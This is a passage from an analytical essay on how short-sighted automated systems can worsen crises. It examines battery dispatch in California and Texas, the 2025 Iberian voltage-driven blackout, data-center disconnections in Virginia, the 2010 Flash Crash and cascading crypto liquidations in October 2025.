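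CAISO already had one safeguard, a minimum state of charge. When the day-ahead market showed a shortage, operators chose critical hours for the next day, and the software calculated how much energy each battery had to keep for them. During the heat wave those hours were usually six to nine in the evening. The rule was active on September 6, yet the batteries still discharged early. One reason is that the five-minute dispatch program took account of a battery's later requirement only once it came within the program's window, so the safeguard was limited by the same short window as the dispatch it was meant to correct. Bautista Alderete's slides mark the first dispatch run whose window included the requirement.

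Holding energy in batteries can also cause a shortage. On August 16, 2023, prices rose as high as the $1,000 cap between 3:45 and about 4:55 p.m. while minimum-charge limits were holding back about 20 batteries. Bushnell and colleagues think the limits may have caused the spike by suddenly removing supply, although CAISO had not explained the spike. The minimum-charge rule expired the following month.

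Owners can also set an end-of-hour target, a range for how much energy the battery should hold when the hour ends. The dispatch program must meet it whatever the price. Suppose a battery holds 325 megawatt-hours. Its owner expects to add 50 during the hour and, to be safe, sets a minimum of 360. If prices jump after the battery has added only 20, it must still charge another 15 at the higher price. Owners therefore rarely use these targets, and those who do lose their right to side payments for that hour and the one before.

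In an emergency, operators can give batteries manual instructions. In 2022 they could order only a level of output, not an amount of stored energy, and this sometimes backfired. In 2021 the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring gave the example of a 100-megawatt-hour battery that is already 80% full. If operators instruct it to charge at 100 megawatts for the next hour, it must first discharge its 80 megawatt-hours to make room, possibly at a loss. Operators could hold a battery's energy by ordering zero output, as they did in about 64% of their battery instructions during the heat wave, but owners were not paid for the sales they missed.

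Since late 2023, operators have been able to order a battery to hold a given amount of energy until a given time, and CAISO pays the owner for the earnings lost by waiting. Bushnell and colleagues consider this an improvement but doubt that it can be the main tool. Operators can manage one or two large plants by hand, but California has more than a hundred batteries. If operators hold only some, the software drains the others, and if they hold too many, there may not be enough supply left at any price to cover a small change in demand. The payments also treat owners unequally, because an owner is paid when operators hold a battery back but not when the battery waits because of the owner's high bid.

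The remaining option is to let bids reflect the full opportunity cost. In May 2024 CAISO proposed allowing batteries to bid above 1,000 dollars on very expensive days, up to the fourth-highest hourly price it expected. Bushnell and colleagues supported the change but warned that it would not shorten the 75-minute delay. Higher bids also add no energy to the system, so if every plant with spare capacity has a limited supply of energy, they change only which plant runs out first.

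### California's rules in 2026

CAISO has repaired some of the 2022 problems. It fixed the charging fault, and since November 2023 its software has estimated the energy that regulation will use, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). That report still gives the five-minute program's window as 65 minutes, and owners must still submit their real-time bids 75 minutes before the hour. By June 2026, storage capacity had reached 16,531 megawatts, four times its level during the heat wave.

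CAISO's *Storage Design and Modeling* (July 2026) proposes that owners submit one price for ending the window with more or less energy than planned, instead of prices for charging and discharging in each hour. In real time, the plan would come from the day-ahead market. The program would compare the owner's price with the profit from using the energy now.

The owner could supply the missing continuation value by setting a price for the energy left at the end of the window. In the earlier example, if that price were 1,900 dollars per megawatt-hour, selling at 1,100 would lose 800 dollars per megawatt-hour, so the program would wait until 18:00 even though its window is still only 65 minutes long. This works only if the owner's forecast is good. If the owner set the price at 1,000 dollars, the battery would again be empty at 20:00.

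Pacific Gas & Electric and a traders' association, the Western Power Trading Forum, objected that a single price could oversimplify how batteries operate, overlook limits that apply within the window, and create new ways to bid strategically. Two other companies saw value in the idea but wanted to keep the hourly bids. CAISO presented the single price as a concept for discussion and planned a final draft of its wider storage proposals by the end of 2026.

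A more immediate dispute is about market power. When a full transmission line leaves few competitors in an area, CAISO can replace a high bid with a default bid, its own estimate of the plant's cost. For a battery, that estimate must include opportunity cost, which doesn't appear on a fuel bill. A high estimate helps keep energy stored for later, but it also lets an owner with little competition charge too much.

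For a four-hour battery, CAISO's July proposal sets the default bid at 1.4 times the fourth-highest day-ahead price, multiplied by 1.4 again until the expensive hours begin. If the fourth-highest price is 100 dollars, the default bid is 196 dollars in the afternoon and 140 in the evening. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *Supplemental Comments on Storage Design and Modeling* (2026) objected that opportunity cost should fall sharply in the evening, when few better hours remain. The department's formula gives 154 dollars in the afternoon and 88 in the evening. Using data from 2024 and 2025, the department found that CAISO's default bids would exceed actual prices by an average of 74% between 5 and 9 p.m.

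The lower default bids would rarely have emptied a battery too soon. Even if CAISO had replaced every bid with them, batteries would have had energy for 91.6% of the day's most expensive intervals, against 99.8% under CAISO's formula. CAISO's rules actually exposed batteries to replacement in only 5.8% of intervals, and taking that into account, the figures are 99.6% and 99.9%. The case against the higher bids is strong for ordinary days but weaker for days like September 6, 2022, because results averaged over two years can hide a failure on the few days when stored energy matters most. The monitor also supports an adjustment for days when real-time prices rise well above the day-ahead forecast, but did not include it in these calculations.

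### Texas, a year later

Texas had its own emergency on September 6, 2023, exactly a year after California's. It resembled California's in some ways, since the evening was hot, solar output was falling and some batteries ran out. Texas's five-minute dispatch was also more short-sighted than California's.

*System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2023) gives the timeline for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Demand was high and wind was weak in the north and west, and at 2:57 p.m. ERCOT began using reserves to serve demand. By evening South Texas still had unused generation, but sending more of it north overloaded a transmission line, so operators had to turn some plants down. At 7:10 p.m. the grid's frequency, which should stay close to 60 hertz, began to fall. It reached 59.769 hertz by 7:25, and ERCOT declared a level 2 emergency and disconnected large customers that it pays to accept such interruptions.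 The frequency recovered within 12 minutes, and ERCOT did not need to order outages.

ERCOT's data showed more than 2,000 megawatts of fast reserves when the frequency began to fall. Woodfin concluded that this should have been enough to prevent the drop if the plants had been responding correctly and reporting accurate data. ERCOT's *PUCT Remand of NPRR1186* (2024) states that several batteries with reserve obligations had run out of energy, which may partly explain why the reserves did not prevent the drop.

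None of this shows that myopia caused the emergency. Some reserves had been in use for more than four hours by then, which could exhaust a battery under a far-sighted plan too. The transmission limit and the false reserve data would have been problems whatever the planning window. Woodfin and Ögelman (2023) note in *Summer 2023 Operational and Market Review* that owners of batteries north of the transmission limit generally asked high prices, which suggests that they were trying to save energy. A short horizon may have contributed to some batteries running out, but establishing that would require a record of when and why each one discharged.

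The emergency intensified a dispute over how much energy batteries must hold when they sell reserves. ERCOT wanted them to keep enough to deliver what they had promised. The battery company Eolian (2023) objected that the rule would stop batteries from using available energy during emergencies, and might even force a battery that had just delivered its reserve to start charging again. If that battery switched from supplying 50 megawatts to drawing 50, the grid would have 100 megawatts less when power was already short.

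ERCOT (2023) responded by letting the requirement fall over each hour. A battery that had sold 50 megawatts of certain reserves would need to hold 50 megawatt-hours at the start of the hour and nothing by the end. This would free the energy for use within the hour, but a battery with the same obligation in the next hour would need to hold 50 megawatt-hours again when that hour began.

The state's utility commission sent the rule back in January 2024. One commissioner called it discriminatory because gas, coal and nuclear plants fail too, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Regulator quashes ERCOT's proposed state-of-charge rules for BESS*. That is a fair objection to the penalties, but a battery's ability to deliver depends on what it did earlier, while a gas plant that works at six will usually still have fuel at eight. The commission approved an amended version on April 11, 2024, according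 to ERCOT.

Holding back too much capacity can also be expensive. In June 2023 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, introduced a new reserve product that kept capacity out of the energy market even when there was no real shortage. The *2023 State of the Market Report* (2024) by Potomac Economics, the state's independent market monitor, estimates that this doubled average energy prices from June to December and added more than 12 billion dollars to real-time market costs.

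In December 2025 ERCOT launched a redesigned real-time market, about a year earlier than the date Potomac Economics had reported. The software now assigns energy and reserves to plants together every five minutes, so it can shift capacity between them as conditions change. The Public Utility Commission of Texas had described the battery rule as a stopgap until this market arrived, because the new software would account for a battery's state of charge. This addresses the problem of owners offering reserves their batteries cannot deliver, but owners still have to include the value of saving energy for later in the evening in their bids.

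## Plants that protect themselves: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report*, published on March 20, 2026, describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe because it was caused by excessive voltage, not a shortage of power. As the voltage rose, power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained.

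### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Europe's largest transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV) and usually stay between 380 and 420. Too much voltage can damage insulation and electronics, so automatic protection disconnects equipment when the voltage passes a set threshold.

Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. On an alternating-current grid, some equipment takes in energy during one part of each cycle and returns it during another. This back-and-forth flow is reactive power, measured in megavars. It delivers no net energy, but it affects the voltage. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

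In Spain, large gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants had to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. Operators could also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to do this by hand. Wind and solar plants followed a simpler rule, a fixed power factor. If a plant produces *P* megawatts, it absorbs

*Q = k · P*

megavars, where *k* is a constant. With *k* = 0.2, a plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs 20 megavars. At 50 megawatts it absorbs 10, whether the voltage is 390 kV or 430.

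### From oscillations to collapse

The trouble began with oscillations, or regular swings in power and voltage. One started at 12:03 p.m. and lasted almost five minutes. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, traces it to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz, in the southwest. From 12:19 to 12:22, distant regions of the European grid swung against each other in a slower oscillation.

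Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports to France by 1,300 megawatts and to Portugal by 545. Both measures left less power on each line, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

The next 84 seconds went as follows, according to ENTSO-E's panel and *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's detailed account of the final report.

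| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Net demand on local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar disconnects | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking wind and solar plants with it | 355 MW |
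| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops and the grid collapses | |

The voltage near Granada was 417.9 kV just before the transformer there disconnected and rose to 424 kV afterwards, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual findings. At one of the Badajoz sites, the last readings before the plants disconnected were between 430 and 434 kV. The third group of disconnections raised the voltage above 435 kV.

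With so much generation gone, the grid's frequency fell, and emergency systems automatically disconnected customers to rebalance supply and demand. These systems worked as intended, but their designers had prepared for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers also reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage further.

### Solar plants that cut output quickly

A solar plant can save money by stopping production when the price of electricity turns negative. At minus 10 euros per megawatt-hour, a plant selling 100 megawatts at that price loses 1,000 euros for every hour it runs. Its inverters, the electronics that connect the panels to the grid, can cut output within seconds.

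But at a fixed power factor, the plant also stops absorbing reactive power. If twenty plants like the one in the example respond to the same price at once, the grid loses 400 megavars of absorption, more than twice the 165 lost with the Granada transformer. The lines also carry less power, which raises the voltage further. Ramp limits caused trouble in five-minute dispatch because plants could not change their output fast enough, whereas here the plants change it too fast. The panel found that some plants without a ramp limit could change their output about as abruptly as an operator switching equipment.

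It is much less clear that negative prices caused the cuts on April 28. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the final report gives a rapid solar reduction after negative prices as an example of a general risk. Red Eléctrica mentions price-driven changes as an example of how fast inverters can act, but it attributes the reduction in the minute before the first large disconnection to plants following their scheduled dispatch. The panel's briefing describes fast changes in the plants' output targets but doesn't give price as the reason.

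The market influenced which plants reduced their output. To lower exports after the oscillations, Red Eléctrica bought reductions from the cheapest bidders, which were mostly solar plants in the south. That market treats all of Spain as a single point, so it could not favor plants whose cuts would disturb the voltage less. These purchases may explain part of the 500 megawatts, but how much is unclear from Red Eléctrica's account.

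### Plants that disconnected to protect themselves

When one plant disconnects to protect itself, it can cause others to do the same. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that five plants disconnect at 432, 434, 436, 438 and 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. At 431 kV, all five keep running. If the voltage rises to 432 kV, the first plant disconnects, which raises it to 435 kV. The second then disconnects, raising it to 438 kV. The third and fourth disconnect together, the voltage reaches 444 kV, and the fifth disconnects too. An initial rise of 1 kV has disconnected all five plants, although the protection at each one worked as intended. If every threshold had been 440 kV or higher, the same rise would have disconnected none of them.

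Spain's rules left little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which plants could disconnect. They allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants had thresholds below those limits, or disconnected instantly when a short delay would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

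The Granada transformer disconnected although the voltage on the transmission side was normal. Red Eléctrica considers this disconnection incorrect and infers that the problem was the voltage ratio between the transformer's two sides. The ratio suited the low voltages of a few minutes earlier and may not have adjusted quickly enough, leaving the voltage too high on the plants' side.

Some plants may have disconnected for reasons other than self-protection. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the investigating panel as acknowledging that it could not identify why some plants disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. The panel also could not determine the exact order of the fastest events.

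### Would a longer horizon have helped?

More foresight would probably not have kept the plants connected. Suppose the third plant in the example has a perfect forecast, which shows at 431 kV that the voltage is about to reach 438 kV. If the only aim is to protect the plant's own equipment, the best choice is to disconnect immediately, which starts the cascade sooner. An owner who also considers the income lost in a long blackout might prefer to stay connected, but one plant alone may not be able to hold the voltage down. Staying is worthwhile only if enough other plants stay too, and the owner can get that assurance from a rule that binds every plant but not from a longer planning horizon.

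The same is true of the price response. A solar plant that plans a whole day ahead will still stop producing when prices are negative, because its income doesn't depend on how it affects its neighbors' voltage.

There is stronger evidence that missing requirements contributed to the blackout. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and wind and solar plants could have provided some of those reserves. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from a British energy research center, notes that these plants had the technical ability to control voltage but were not required to. Red Eléctrica had proposed such a requirement and was waiting for regulators to approve it.

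Several large conventional generators that were already required to supply reactive power delivered the required amount less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how they should respond to fast changes, and they faced no penalty for falling short. According to Enlit, the panel found that similar gaps had occurred in Spain before April 28.

The grid operator's decisions are the best evidence for short-sightedness. Disconnecting shunt reactors at 12:03 and 12:16 corrected low voltage at the time but left less equipment available to handle the high voltage at 12:32. After the second oscillation, operators asked for another gas plant in the south to help control voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

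An earlier decision contributed to this. When a plant in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before, Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025.

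The blackout still differs from the case of California's batteries, where the software's planning window ended before the evening. Red Eléctrica's plan for voltage control covered all 24 hours of the day but left too little margin for an event like this one. Planning further ahead would not have fixed that. A larger reserve would have helped, as would reactors that could reconnect automatically within seconds.

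Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish companies that operate power plants, paid for EPRI's review. Red Eléctrica (2026) maintains that the panel's report shows no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout.

### Local rules and central coordination

The final report contains 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the causes of the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). About half of the 13 would change how individual equipment or networks operate, and the rest would add to central planning and monitoring.

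| Local rules and settings | Central coordination |
|---|---|
| Plants respond to voltage instead of using a fixed power factor | Indicators that warn of a weakened grid |
| Plants change their output more gradually | National plans for enough reactive power |
| Shunt reactors switch automatically | A real-time view of reactive power reserves |
| Protection settings match the grid's needs | A Europe-wide framework for damping oscillations |
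| Small solar systems stay connected through brief high voltage | Faster detection of oscillations |
| Spain keeps its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV | Reviews of unexpected disconnections |
| | Research into unmonitored small generators |

The division is not perfectly clean, since grid operators would have to check the plants' protection settings. None of the local changes asks a plant to look further ahead. The first replaces *Q = k · P* with a rule that depends on voltage, such as

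*Q = m · (V − 400)*

where *V* is the voltage in kilovolts and *m* sets the strength of the response. With *m* = 1, a plant absorbs 20 megavars at 420 kV and 30 at 430, up to the limit of its equipment. When a neighbor disconnects and the voltage rises, the plant now counteracts the rise. It needs no forecast and no contact with other plants to do so.

Central coordination is still necessary, because a plant's own voltage doesn't show whether the region has enough reactive power in reserve. The panel recommends that operators allow for rapid voltage changes when they plan the day and in real time. Its recommendations are voluntary, but Spain had already changed its main rule. Several trade associations wrote in a joint statement, quoted by PV Tech, that a procedure allowing renewable plants to help control voltage took full effect on March 17, 2026.

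### Data centers in Virginia

Customers can also disconnect to protect themselves. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, investigated. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that grid operators had not anticipated the drop in demand.

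When a fault briefly lowers the voltage, a data center's batteries take over to protect its computers. After several faults in a short time, many backup systems stay disconnected from the grid until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach. This makes sense for the data center because repeated faults suggest that more may follow, and planning further ahead could make disconnecting look even more sensible.

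The lost demand did not return for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. Losing demand raises both frequency and voltage, and operators had to bring the voltage back down, although it never reached a dangerous level. There may have been no cascade partly because the data centers disconnected in response to low voltage. Disconnecting them raised the voltage, which would have eased the conditions that made others disconnect. In Spain, plants disconnected because the voltage was high, which raised it further.

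NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in August 2024. In a 2025 presentation, NERC asked whether these users should have to register with it and whether its reliability standards needed requirements for connecting them. It then issued a formal recommendation to grid companies, which had until January 28, 2026, to respond in full, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. That month, NERC (2026) also announced a review of how cryptocurrency mines react to voltage dips.

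The disconnections have since grown. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that another 230 kV fault in the same utility's area caused about 3,800 megawatts of load to switch to backup power, the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had ever experienced. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes; NERC's standards allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the fault had cleared normally and that the data centers should have stayed connected.

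## Market crashes driven by trading and liquidation programs: May 2010 and October 2025

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American stock prices collapsed and then recovered, with no news that could explain either move. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of that loss in the next fifteen minutes.

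On the afternoon of the May 2010 crash, the market ran out of liquidity, the quantity that other traders are ready to buy or sell near the current price. Much of it comes from market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell and hold only a small stock for a short time. Cryptocurrencies also crashed in October 2025, and a different kind of program made the fall worse by automatically selling the holdings of traders who might soon be unable to cover their losses.

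### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A buyer gains $50 for every point the index rises and loses $50 for every point it falls. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

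At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Aldrich and colleagues identify as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the stocks it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors, arbitrageurs, and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. The arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the matching stocks, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon held about as many contracts as they were willing to, and they began selling to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

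Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day. At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, last revised in 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

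Individual stocks took longer to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. These orders now reached a market with few buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

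### How reselling sped up the selling program

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume is less cautious than it looks. It sells faster when many others are trading, but also when one contract changes hands several times. Suppose a high-frequency trader buys a contract from the program and sells it to a second trader, who sells it to a third. That one contract has produced three trades, and the program sells more in response to all three.

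Let *V(t)* be the number of contracts traded in minute *t*, *B* the trading that would happen without the program, and *m* the number of times each of the program's contracts changes hands within the minute. Then

*V(t) = B + m · 0.09 · V(t−1)*

The table uses invented numbers. Other trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, and the program starts by selling 9% of that.

| Minute | Program sells, *m* = 1 | Total volume | Program sells, *m* = 6 | Total volume |
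|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,386 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 1,648 | 19,891 |

If nobody resells the contracts, the program levels off at about 990 contracts a minute. If each one changes hands six times, it levels off at about 1,960, even though no additional investor wants to keep a contract. At twelve times or more, volume never levels off, because 12 × 0.09 is more than one and each minute's sales lead to larger sales in the next. Kyle (2014) describes the same loop in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Traders passed contracts around like a hot potato, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

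Based on figures from Kirilenko and colleagues, trading over the previous three days averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At 9% of that rate, selling 75,000 contracts would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes, but the real sale took about twenty minutes. Reselling accounts for only part of the difference, because the market was unusually busy that day even before the program started.

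### Small inventories and a large sale

Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every E-mini trade over four days, with a code for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They used the three days before the crash to find accounts that bought and sold constantly but held little. They called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. High Frequency Traders accounted for about 34% of trading volume on those three days, and Market Makers for about 10%.

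Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on the day of the crash or before it, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and 2:45:28, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The intermediaries could hold only a fraction of that difference, so the price had to fall until someone else would buy the rest.

Such limits make sense for each trader. A trader who held 4,000 contracts through the whole fall would have lost about 11 million dollars, and one who held 75,000 would have lost more than 200 million. Kirilenko and colleagues cite economic theory to explain why the limits are too low for the market as a whole. Being in the market all the time costs money, so market makers keep only as much capacity as is profitable on ordinary days, and a large enough sale overwhelms them.

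The high-frequency traders were very good at predicting price moves over the next second. On ordinary days, they accounted for 34% of the selling by traders who accepted a standing offer to buy. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before the price dropped a step and 15% for the first 100 afterwards. They sold just before the fall, then mostly waited for others to accept their offers. The pattern was similar on May 6, and the statistical relation between their holdings and the price did not change significantly as the market fell.

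The 2014 version of the paper concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price fell considerably further. The same trading rule that makes a price change happen a fraction of a second sooner on a calm day can use up the few remaining buy orders when the market is falling.

The selling program is the clearest case of short-sightedness here. Each point by which it lowered the price cost the fund $50 on every contract it had yet to sell. At 2:45 about 40,000 contracts remained, so each point cost the fund $2 million. A program that minimized the cost of the whole sale would have counted that loss and had a reason to slow down. This program used the last minute's volume and did not account for the price or the contracts still to be sold. Its 9% limit was meant to keep the sale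 small relative to the market, but it relied on volume as a measure of how many buyers there were, and volume was a poor measure that afternoon.

The evidence that the high-frequency traders' short horizons were to blame is weaker. Anyone who bought at the bottom and held for 23 minutes made 6.4%, but nobody could be sure of that gain at 2:45. Bad economic news had come from Europe that day, and a trader with a half-hour horizon who didn't know why prices were falling might also have sold. Longer horizons also would not have given these traders more capital. The accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders took on most of the imbalance, and they may have been able to hold more futures because they were selling stocks at the same time, which offset the risk. If so, their ability to buy had little to do with a longer horizon.

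### The exchange's objections

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed the importance the joint report gave to the fund's sale. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes the fund made less than 5% of all sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group also called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. CME Group (2015) still maintained that the futures market had not caused the crash.

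The last figure fits the regulators' account, in which the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The 5% figure also makes sense, because the program sold 9% of the *previous* minute's volume, so its share of current trading shrank whenever volume was growing. If volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is 5% of the new.

More importantly, a share of total volume understates what the program did to the market, because much of that volume came from traders who resold almost at once. The net figures are more telling. The program's 35,000 contracts were slightly more than the whole gap of 33,944 between long-term selling and long-term buying. By this rough count, the two would have nearly balanced without it. (It is rough because other investors would have behaved differently if the price had not been falling.)

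CME Group's objection holds for the final minutes, the steepest part of the fall. The program's share was under 5%, so most of the selling came from others, who were reacting to a price that the program had helped to push down.

### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, stress that large sellers depend on arbitrage between markets. Investors can buy the S&P 500 as a future in Chicago, as a fund called SPY, or as 500 separate stocks. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices together, so someone selling futures in Chicago indirectly reaches buyers of stocks in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen find suggestive evidence that this link broke down during the crash, leaving the seller with only the buyers in its own market. They show that this can be extremely costly for a large seller.

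Under this explanation, the traders' short horizons matter somewhat less, because the same inventory limits might have been high enough if buyers elsewhere had remained accessible. But the selling program's design appears more at fault, because a program that tracked the price it was getting would have detected that the buyers had gone.

### The spoofing case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, whom US authorities accused of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he used a program that placed four to six very large sell orders, always at least three or four price steps above the best offer, and moved them with the market so that they would almost never be filled. On May 6, 2010, the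 program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all standing sell orders.

Sarao admitted to the CFTC's findings, including that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He also pleaded guilty in a criminal case. He could have faced centuries in prison, but a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

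Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the May 2010 crash. If they did, the crash would be a poor example of harm from short-sighted components, since one of the components was a deliberate fraud. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the order book millisecond by millisecond and found the imbalance between buy and sell orders, but only at prices far from the market. On the sample days they tested, orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. The timing is also evidence against the theory, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall began, and removing sell orders should, if anything, have supported the price.

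An indirect effect is harder to rule out. If other programs were monitoring imbalances deep in the order book, Sarao's orders could have caused them to leave the market before 2:40. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can disprove this because the programs' code is not available. They favor the joint report's explanation, a nervous market plus one large sale carried out in a disruptive way. In their simulation, the chance of another such crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who take liquidity to slower investors who trade on estimates of what the shares are worth.

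### Borrowed money and forced sales in October 2025

Widely reported estimates put forced closures of cryptocurrency positions on October 10 and 11, 2025, at about 19 billion dollars. Most of this trading takes place in perpetual futures. Like the E-mini, these contracts pay out according to a price, in this case the price of a coin such as Bitcoin, but they never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's.

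A trader has to deposit only part of a position's value, and this deposit is called margin. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a study of how these exchanges stay solvent, gives an example in which a price fall of roughly 10% wipes out a trader's 1,000-dollar deposit, which implies a position of about 10,000 dollars. If the price fell further, the exchange would owe the traders on the winning side money that it could not collect from the loser. A liquidation engine prevents this by closing the position while some of the deposit is left, which means selling if the trader has bet on a rising price.

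A hypothetical example shows how one forced sale can lead to another. Three traders each buy 100 one-coin contracts at 100 dollars per coin, with different deposits. The liquidation engine closes a position when losses reduce its deposit to 500 dollars, and each forced sale lowers the price by 4 dollars.

| Account | Deposit | Price that triggers the sale | Price after the sale | Left of the deposit |
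|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $95 | $91 | $300 |
| B | $1,400 | $91 | $87 | $300 |
| C | $1,800 | $87 | $83 | $300 |

Bad news lowers the price from 100 to 95. The engine sells A's position at an average of 93, so A loses 700 dollars and the exchange loses nothing. But the sale lowers the price to 91, which triggers the sale of B's position, and that sale lowers the price to C's trigger. The three sales turn a 5-dollar fall into a 17-dollar fall, even though each one protects the lender as intended. If each sale had lowered the price by only 3 dollars, the price would have stopped at 92 and B and C would have kept their positions.

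The thresholds work much like those of the Spanish power plants that disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. Whether foresight would help depends on who holds the accounts. If three separate lenders hold them, A's lender gains nothing by protecting B, and a forecast of 83 dollars would make it sell sooner. If one exchange holds all three, selling A's position creates the exchange's next problem, as in five-minute dispatch, and an engine that looked ahead could sell more slowly. But the exchange may see little reason to do so, because in the example the traders bear all the losses. It benefits from slowing down only when prices might fall too fast for the deposits to cover the losses.

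### When deposits run out

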